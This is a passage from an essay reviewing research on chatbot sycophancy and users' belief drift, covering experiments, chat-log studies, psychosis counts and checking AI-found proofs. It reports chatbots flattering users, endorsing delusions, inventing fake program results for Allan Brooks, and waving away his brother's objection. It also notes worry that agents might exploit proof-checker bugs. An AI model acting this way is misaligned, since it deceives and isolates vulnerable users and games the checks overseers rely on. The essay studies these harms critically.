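The simulated user starts out undecided, but most people don't think there is a 50 percent chance that they live in a false universe. Someone who gave an idea a 1 percent chance would need 23 net confirmations to become 99 percent sure of it, compared with 12 for the undecided user. She would also rarely voice the idea, so a sycophantic chatbot would usually support the opposite view. The model is therefore better at explaining how a serious suspicion becomes near-certainty than how someone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

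The claim in the model is also either true or false, so any evidence against the falsehood supports the truth, and the user can always correct her belief. Someone with an elaborate theory can instead change it to fit an objection, as the angle trisectors did when they answered Dudley with longer proofs. A chatbot could help by suggesting the changes.

The biggest simplification is that the chatbot is the user's only source. Suppose she is already nearly certain of the falsehood and voices it in every round. An always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot then gives her 0.28 net confirmations per round on average (0.64 − 0.36), while each honest piece of evidence from elsewhere removes 0.2 on average. One outside piece of evidence per round would not stop her drift, but two would slowly bring her back. If the chatbot could make things up, she would need more than five per round.

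So even a modest amount of corrective contact could prevent many spirals, as long as the user trusts it as much as she trusts the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues say we can't expect people to be more robust than their ideal user. But this is only true for people who rely on the chatbot alone, so an ordinary person with several honest friends might do better than the ideal user, who talks only to the chatbot.

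### When the chatbot chooses the examples

Batista and Griffiths make a similar argument that allows for many possible explanations instead of two. If a chatbot produces examples that fit a user's guess, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, she will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

In a test of this, 557 people tried to solve a puzzle from the psychologist Peter Wason. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but here the rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed each participant more examples. Each time, the participants gave their best guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

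| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Every example the chatbot was supposed to show fit the real rule, so the examples misled people without being false. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so they couldn't tell from it that the guess was wrong. With random examples, most participants still didn't find the rule, but they learned that their guesses were wrong.

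The chatbot with no special instructions behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. This suggests that ordinary chatbots can mislead people in the way the theory predicts, at least in this game. But the study took only about five minutes, and nobody had any attachment to their guess. People were also more likely to quit before giving a final confidence rating when they saw random examples (16.1 percent) than when the examples fit their guess (1.8 percent), which could have distorted the comparison.

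The experiment also didn't include anyone who worked without a chatbot. In Wason's original version, people proposed their own number sequences and mostly chose ones that fit their guess. A person might do just as badly alone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the chatbot made things worse.

### Arguments about politics and quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested beliefs that people care about more. Across three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group talked about dogs and cats instead, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih,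 2026). Validation made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and questioning had the opposite effect.

In one of the experiments, with 1,183 people, some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, and others simply validated the participant or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Other results also suggest that selective evidence matters more than tone. In the number puzzle, 11.8 percent of people found the rule with a chatbot told to praise them, about twice as many as with the ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice changed people's judgments about as much whether its wording was cold or warm.

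So making a chatbot less gushing might do little to protect users. It could make its sycophancy harder to notice, since participants in the political experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot criticized them. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human did not weaken its effect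 on their judgments.

These experiments compared approving chatbots with critical ones and didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some or even most of the difference could therefore come from the critical chatbots persuading people that they had behaved badly.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a personal conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that criticism from a chatbot may change people's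 minds more than its approval does, which would be encouraging for anyone designing an AI reflection partner.

### Why ordinary chatbots may moderate people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence that sycophancy doesn't usually make people more extreme, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

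The standard chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Among people who didn't use a chatbot, the choices of the two sides differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. People who talked to it also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

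This may be because 38 percent of the points the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. People have usually already thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so they can learn more from a few opposing points than from many supporting ones. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, the chatbot reports only one of two headlines each round. If it reported both truthfully, the user would get a fair sample of the evidence however much the chatbot flattered her.

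When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This version also raised people's certainty more than the standard one did, but apparently reduced their errors less. Rising confidence with a smaller gain in accuracy is at least a step towards belief drift.

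The two chatbots Conlon and Schwardmann used, running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, and newer models were not steadily becoming more sycophantic. They also note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. These results suggest that a short conversation with an ordinary chatbot doesn't usually make people's views more extreme. But most participants had probably never thought about these decisions. Someone who has spent months on a theory of physics may ask a chatbot to develop it rather than to help choose between two options, and would then hear fewer opposing points.

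### Three weeks of agreement

Drift takes many steps, so experiments with a single conversation could miss it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Every other day, those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it, such as relationships, careers and habits.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and they didn't become more certain over time. They were also no less intellectually humble. This is evidence against a general tendency to spiral, but the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. A user couldn't spend three weeks developing one theory with a chatbot that had a record of it, which is presumably how a spiral would work.

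The chatbot affected people's relationships instead. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made people feel they had already talked about their problem enough and expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

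These differences are small, but they may matter more for drift than a small rise in certainty would. If people stop discussing their ideas with friends, they lose some of the outside evidence that could correct what a sycophantic chatbot tells them. They could become epistemically isolated even if they see other people as often as before.

Studies conflict on whether people want this much agreement. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them, in which case companies would have little commercial reason to change it.

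### A delusion for two

Psychiatrists call a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other *folie à deux*, French for "madness of two". The two typically live closely together and see few other people. Often one develops the delusion first and the other adopts it, so each can point to someone who agrees.

Dohnány and colleagues think something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes surer and says more, and all of this stays in the conversation and influences the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot only has to continue in the role the conversation has given it, whether or not it believes anything.

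They tested part of this idea in 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying degrees of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the loop can arise between two language models, but the researchers had told both what character to play, and a model imitating a paranoid person may be much easier to influence than a real one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some support from real conversations. It found that influence in both directions fit users' chat logs better than influence from the user alone.

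The comparison with folie à deux suggests that neither partner would have gone as far alone. But a human partner in a shared delusion usually defends it, while a chatbot may drop it as soon as the user challenges it or starts a new conversation, so the chatbot's half of the delusion should be easier to break if the user wants to. The user also has to keep bringing the suspicion back, so the person must be part of the explanation. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. They acknowledge that much of their account is speculative and that nobody knows how common these loops are.

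### From one user to everyone

A similar loop could affect a whole society. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call this the lock-in hypothesis. AI models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users. The users then write more text expressing those beliefs, and developers train the next models on it. Each time, people may take the model's agreement for independent support when it comes partly from their own opinions.

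Suppose some evidence makes people 60 percent sure of a claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing supports the claim equally strongly, and they count its support as new evidence. Their odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which makes them 69 percent sure. If the next model is trained on what they write now, they become 84 percent sure, and after a third model, 96 percent. Nobody has learned anything new about the claim, and if it is false, almost everyone is now confident in a false belief.

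Chandra and colleagues' chatbot makes users' beliefs diverge by strengthening whatever belief each user expresses, whereas lock-in would make their beliefs converge. Both could happen at once if models agree with users' personal theories but spread the same standard opinions on everything else.

Qiu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with simulations and with data from real conversations with GPT models, in which diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This drop fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for. A loop that works through training on users' writing should take at least one generation of models before it has a visible effect, so a sudden drop at a release could instead mean that the new model gave everyone more similar answers.

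## How often do chatbot users drift into delusion, and who are they?

Nobody could ethically run an experiment to see whether a chatbot can make people delusional, so the evidence on serious cases comes from chat logs, medical records and the accounts of people who recovered. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, gave reporters his entire conversation, so we can follow his case unusually closely.

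### Three weeks with ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old divorced father with no history of mental illness, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes what followed. Brooks remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It later described his vague idea about numbers that change over time as revolutionary. When Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked at midnight whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

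ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and wrote programs to test it. When the programs made little progress, it invented successful results, including a claim that the theory had broken the encryption that protects payments. Brooks couldn't read the code. At ChatGPT's urging, he warned the US National Security Agency and many security experts, but only one person replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks the others were silent because his findings were so serious.

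He spent about 300 hours on the conversation, writing 90,000 words and getting more than a million back. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. These checks were not independent, because every answer came from the same source and built on the same conversation.

Brooks reasoned alone despite having plenty of people around him, like Bob Berenz, the electrician who rejected relativity. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, whose enthusiasm encouraged him. His older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks passed this on to ChatGPT, which wrote a long message explaining why his brother was wrong, and Brooks began playing down the theory around his brother. Most experts ignored Brooks, and he had a ready explanation for his brother's objection, the only one he received.

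Brooks eventually changed his mind after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini initially replied that if chronoarithmics worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein, which was perhaps true but sounded like an endorsement. On 24 May he asked more neutrally how likely it was that someone who had apparently made such a discovery was mistaken. Gemini put the discovery's chance of being real at close to zero. Brooks then spent half an hour copying each chatbot's answers to the other, until ChatGPT took back its claims.

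The Times attributes Gemini's answer to the fact that it was given the whole scenario at once, without the conversation that had built it up. To test other models, its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. But Gemini's first answer to Brooks suggests that starting a new conversation may not be enough if the question is leading.

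Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks had barely eaten or slept, and he was using a lot of cannabis, which can cause psychosis. He replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. He gave up the belief within about an hour of getting a clear objection from a source he trusted, which is unusual for a delusion. Whether or not he was ill, his confidence rose for weeks without any real evidence, so this was a clear case of belief drift.

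### What 19 people's logs contain

Moore and colleagues analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who had experiences like this, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel. Some began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and was later planning a wedding with a character the chatbot played. Another person died by suicide while messaging.

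An AI model classified every message, and on average 15.5 percent of a user's messages showed delusional thinking. The researchers averaged across users because a few people dominate the logs, one of whom sent 31 percent of all messages. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4 percent of their messages, nearly twice the users' rate. This doesn't show that the chatbots led users into delusion, because longer messages are more likely to contain a delusional remark, and chatbots can write far more than their users. ChatGPT, for example, wrote about 11 words for every word Brooks wrote.

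Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages, though one of their chart captions gives the figure as more than 70 percent. The category is broad and includes both praise and encouragement, which appeared in 65 percent of chatbot messages, and restating what the user had said, which good listeners also do.

The classifier also made many mistakes. When people checked 20 messages for each category, they agreed with it on eight of the 12 user messages it had marked as delusional. They agreed on only four of the 13 chatbot messages it had marked as claiming that the user or their ideas had grand significance. I would treat all of these percentages as rough.

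### Who was influencing whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the same logs to examine whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. It classified each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how much earlier delusional messages raised the odds that the next one would be delusional. Users and chatbots can each influence themselves and each other, so there are four possible paths of influence.

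For each speaker, the model has roughly this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

*z*₁ is the remaining influence of the speaker's own delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the remaining influence of the other party's. Each new delusional message increases one of these, which then fades at a steady rate. The β values measure the strength of each path. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before a message loses half its influence.

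| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, and the chatbots' own earlier messages did the most to keep the delusions going.

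An influence that is weak at any one moment can still matter most if it fades slowly, because its effects build up. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every message, the published decay rates imply that its influence on itself grows to about four times that of a single message. If a user does the same, their influence on the chatbot grows to only about 1.3 times that of a single message, because each message's effect has mostly faded before the next arrives.

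A typical chatbot in these logs had about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion when no earlier messages were delusional. In roughly a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages multiplied the odds by at least 7.4, which would raise a 7 percent chance to 36 percent.

This fits what happened to Brooks. When he became more doubtful, ChatGPT kept defending what it had already told him, whereas a chatbot that only mirrored its user should have become more doubtful too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read his transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors who build on the scene so far.

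A statistical model with influence in both directions fits better, but this shows only that delusional chatbot messages help predict delusional user messages, not that they cause them. If a conversation stays on telepathy for an hour, both the user and the chatbot will keep producing messages about it, and the model may count the shared topic as influence. The classifier's input also included the three messages before the one it was labeling, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. Messages also may not show how firmly users believe what they write.

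### What hospitals and companies count

Chat logs from people who were harmed can't show how common the harm is. The largest count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but the researchers found no evidence that these patients had used AI.

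Of the 28 people with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61 percent were in their first episode, compared with 29 percent of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". That is plausible, but psychosis usually begins in early adulthood and young adults use AI more than older people, so age could explain some of the difference.

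In 64 percent of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had, and in another 21 percent, the delusion was about the chatbot. The chatbot rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms. The researchers judged the cases with a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after the release. But chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians who had read about "AI psychosis" may have become more likely to ask about it.

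A Danish study by Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues found a higher rate. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a region of about 1.4 million people, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that the notes suggested a chatbot may have harmed the mental health of 38 patients.

OpenAI has published estimates that a small percentage of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even one in 10,000 would be 70,000 people.

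| Who was counting | Among whom | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Mental health patients over about 40 months | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 1 in 7,700 |
| Central Denmark | Psychiatric patients | Any apparent harm to mental health from a chatbot | About 1 in 1,400 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | A small percentage |

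The Danish rate is about five times Vanderbilt's, but it covers any harm to mental health, not only psychosis. OpenAI counts signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them, so a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years might count if he asks for a recipe in a disordered message. OpenAI's figure also covers a single week and includes people who never see a psychiatrist.

The hospital figures are probably too low, because they include a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. PsyPost notes that doctors don't routinely ask. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team worked from 187 record entries mentioning AI use, from 73 people. Far more than 73 of those 215,712 patients must have used a chatbot.

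Still, chatbot-linked psychosis doesn't seem to be filling hospitals. Harvard psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading news reports, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

### Cause, or new content for an old illness?

Some psychiatrists suspect that many of these people would have become ill anyway, and that the chatbot only gave their delusions a subject. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology. Milton mentions patients in Vienna in the 1910s who believed that others were controlling them through projectors and X-rays, though nobody thinks X-rays caused their delusions. Later patients had delusions about radio, television and the internet. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any sign of having used it show that this still happens.

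But a chatbot, unlike an X-ray machine, responds to each person's idea and can help develop it. Simulations show that a chatbot's agreement alone can, in principle, lead even a rational user into a delusional spiral. Some of the real people affected had no earlier psychosis.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such user, a 26-year-old woman who hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) adds that she had worked on large language models, so understanding the technology didn't protect her. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

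She had also been losing sleep and taking medication for ADHD, according to *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025). Either could have contributed. She recovered, returned to the chatbot and relapsed. Doctors have good reason to suspect a drug if a patient who reacted to it recovers without it and reacts again on retaking it. Her relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot, because the start of a relapse may itself lead a person back to it. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported her case, calls the general question of cause a "chicken and egg" problem.

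Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* that some of the reported delusions faded once people left the chatbot or asked a different one. This is some of the better evidence that chatbots help keep delusions going. But some episodes pass on their own, and people may leave the chatbot because they have already begun to doubt it.

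Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

I think she is right, and that the word "amplifier" obscures part of the disagreement. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people have mild, odd suspicions. Ten of them would become psychotic anyway, and heavy chatbot use raises that to 15. All 15 had symptoms before the chatbot was involved, so a clinician could reasonably record it as an amplifier in every case, even though five of them would not have become psychotic without it. Vanderbilt's finding that chatbots rarely trigger symptoms is therefore compatible with chatbots causing a good share of the illness or none of it. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly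 or not at all, starting before any of them are ill.

### Were they isolated beforehand?

Sixteen of the 19 people in the chat-log study told the chatbot at least five times that they felt alone, alienated or emotionally disconnected. People agreed with the classifier on nine of the ten messages it marked in this category. But such messages made up only about 2 percent of what users wrote, and anyone who exchanges thousands of messages about their life may complain of loneliness five times.

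The logs also don't establish whether the loneliness came first. Brooks's case suggests that it can come later. He had been through a divorce, worked remotely and had his children only every other week, but he still had close friends and saw his family. He then spent over ten hours a day on the chatbot conversation, evaded his colleagues' questions and hid the theory's importance from his brother. His 13-year-old son noticed how withdrawn he was. Sheffield worries that using AI may also lead patients to isolate themselves.

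Some users did hear objections from other people. One person in the chat-log study showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Brooks also had people willing to disagree. In both cases, the chatbot gave the user reasons to ignore the disagreement, as the leader of an echo chamber does.

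### The people nobody counts

Brooks would probably not appear in a study like Vanderbilt's. The reports mention no hospital visit during those three weeks, and the therapist he saw afterwards judged that he wasn't mentally ill. But his work had suffered, he had neglected his children, and he had told security agencies that the world's encryption was broken.

Milder cases are even less likely to leave a record. Someone might spend two months with a chatbot becoming surer of a mistaken theory of consciousness, while sleeping well, going to work and upsetting nobody. They would have no reason to see a psychiatrist or join a support group, and OpenAI's estimate covers signs of psychosis or mania, not unjustified confidence. Hardly anyone has measured this kind of drift, though it matters most for an AI reflection partner, whose users will mostly be healthy.

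The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest, and it found no rise in certainty among users of a sycophantic chatbot. But its chatbots couldn't remember earlier conversations. OpenAI had given ChatGPT this ability a few months before Brooks asked about pi, and Toner suspects that it makes spirals worse, because even a new chat can continue the story from an earlier one.

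## How can drift be told from discovery?

Allan Brooks was wrong to think that he and a chatbot had made a mathematical discovery, but Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, did make one this way. In April 2026 he posted a proof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he got the proof from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history.

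The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős gave each set a score, and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow towards infinity. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that everyone who had worked on it started with the same standard moves, and that these were a slight wrong turn. The model used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

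Brooks's chatbot spent three weeks building on Brooks's own ideas, whereas Price gave his only the statement of the problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted experts. The raw proof was poor, and Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had once got stuck on the same problem, said an expert had to sift through it to work out the argument. Lichtman and Tao then wrote a shorter version.

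Price was modest, but his proof would have been just as sound if he had spent a month comparing himself to Einstein. We know it is correct because people who could follow the argument checked it.

### What a passed check is worth

How much the result of checking a claim should change our minds depends on how often claims of that kind are true. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and that almost all of them are wrong.

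Suppose that 1 in 1,000 claimed discoveries is sound, and that a reviewer passes 95 percent of sound claims and 5 percent of unsound ones. Out of 100,000 claims, the reviewer passes 95 of the 100 sound ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 unsound ones, so only 1.9 percent of the claims that pass are sound. An amateur whose theory has passed one such review should therefore still expect it to be wrong.

Now suppose that a computer checker also passes 95 percent of sound claims, but only one unsound claim in a million. It would pass 95 sound claims and, on average, 0.1 unsound ones, so a claim that passes is 99.9 percent likely to be sound. The table shows how this probability changes with other invented rates.

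| Share of all claims that are sound | Passed by the reviewer (5% of unsound claims get through) | Passed by a weaker checker (1 in 1,000 gets through) | Passed by a strong checker (1 in a million gets through) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99% | 99.999% |

AI could move claims down this table, because better models produce more proofs that are sound, or it could move them up, because better models also help more people produce plausible nonsense. The direction matters a great deal if a human reviews the claims, but hardly at all if a strong checker does.

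More reviewers help if they make their mistakes independently. In the top row, passing a second reviewer would raise the chance that a claim is sound to 27 percent, and passing a third would raise it to 87 percent. Reviewers who tend to miss the same errors add much less. The chemistry teacher told Dudley that 250 people had found no mistake in his trisection, but they may all have lacked the skill to find one.

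### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he wrote no ordinary paper setting it out. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it. One checking program took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

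The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

They used several because a checker is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to. If agents did, more unsound proofs would get through, and a strong checker could turn into the weaker one in the table. So Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

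### What the checker doesn't check

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement means what its author thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

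Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous for someone with a pet theory. A person could define a "soul" in Lean as a whole number and prove that every soul has another after it. The checker would accept the proof, even though it would show nothing about souls.

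Alpöge could not have made this mistake, because he didn't write the statement. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it. Two separate tools confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement. People had decided what would count as success before they knew the result, as they do in registered clinical trials.

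Many other proofs lack this protection. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who assumed that every file proved its paper's main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight, even if the checker never made an error.

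A checked proof may also leave people without an explanation. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) that someone who works through an ordinary paper should end up deeply understanding why the result is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had barely begun that work when the checks finished. The guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still rested on 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

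A checker also can't show whether a particular person reasoned well, because drift and discovery can end in the same belief. A man who became certain of the Riemann hypothesis in 1995 because of a dream would have drifted even if the hypothesis is true, since his confidence went far beyond his evidence.

### Values have no proof checker

Most of what people think about for years can't be formally checked in Lean. Some of it can be tested in other ways, as when an engineer builds the machine or a forecaster waits to see whether a prediction comes true. Values are the hardest to test. If someone concludes after long thought that insects matter as much as people, or that she owes her parents nothing, it's not clear what could show that she is wrong.

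Philosophers often recommend a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and adjusts both until they fit together. Peter Singer's best-known argument shows how this works. Many people believe three things:

- It would be wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away.
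- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

These can't all be true. A proof checker could confirm that they conflict, but it couldn't determine which one to give up. Singer gives up the second, and many people would rather give up the third. Either choice leaves consistent beliefs, so the method can expose the problem but doesn't determine which solution is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious standard, "coherent extrapolated volition", for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as their wishes would then agree. A single person can apply the same idea by asking what a wiser version of themselves would value. A change of values is then a discovery if it brings them closer to that wiser self,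 and drift if it takes them further away.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to this idea but thinks it settles less than people hope, because someone has to choose how to make the wiser self. He considers three ways of choosing.

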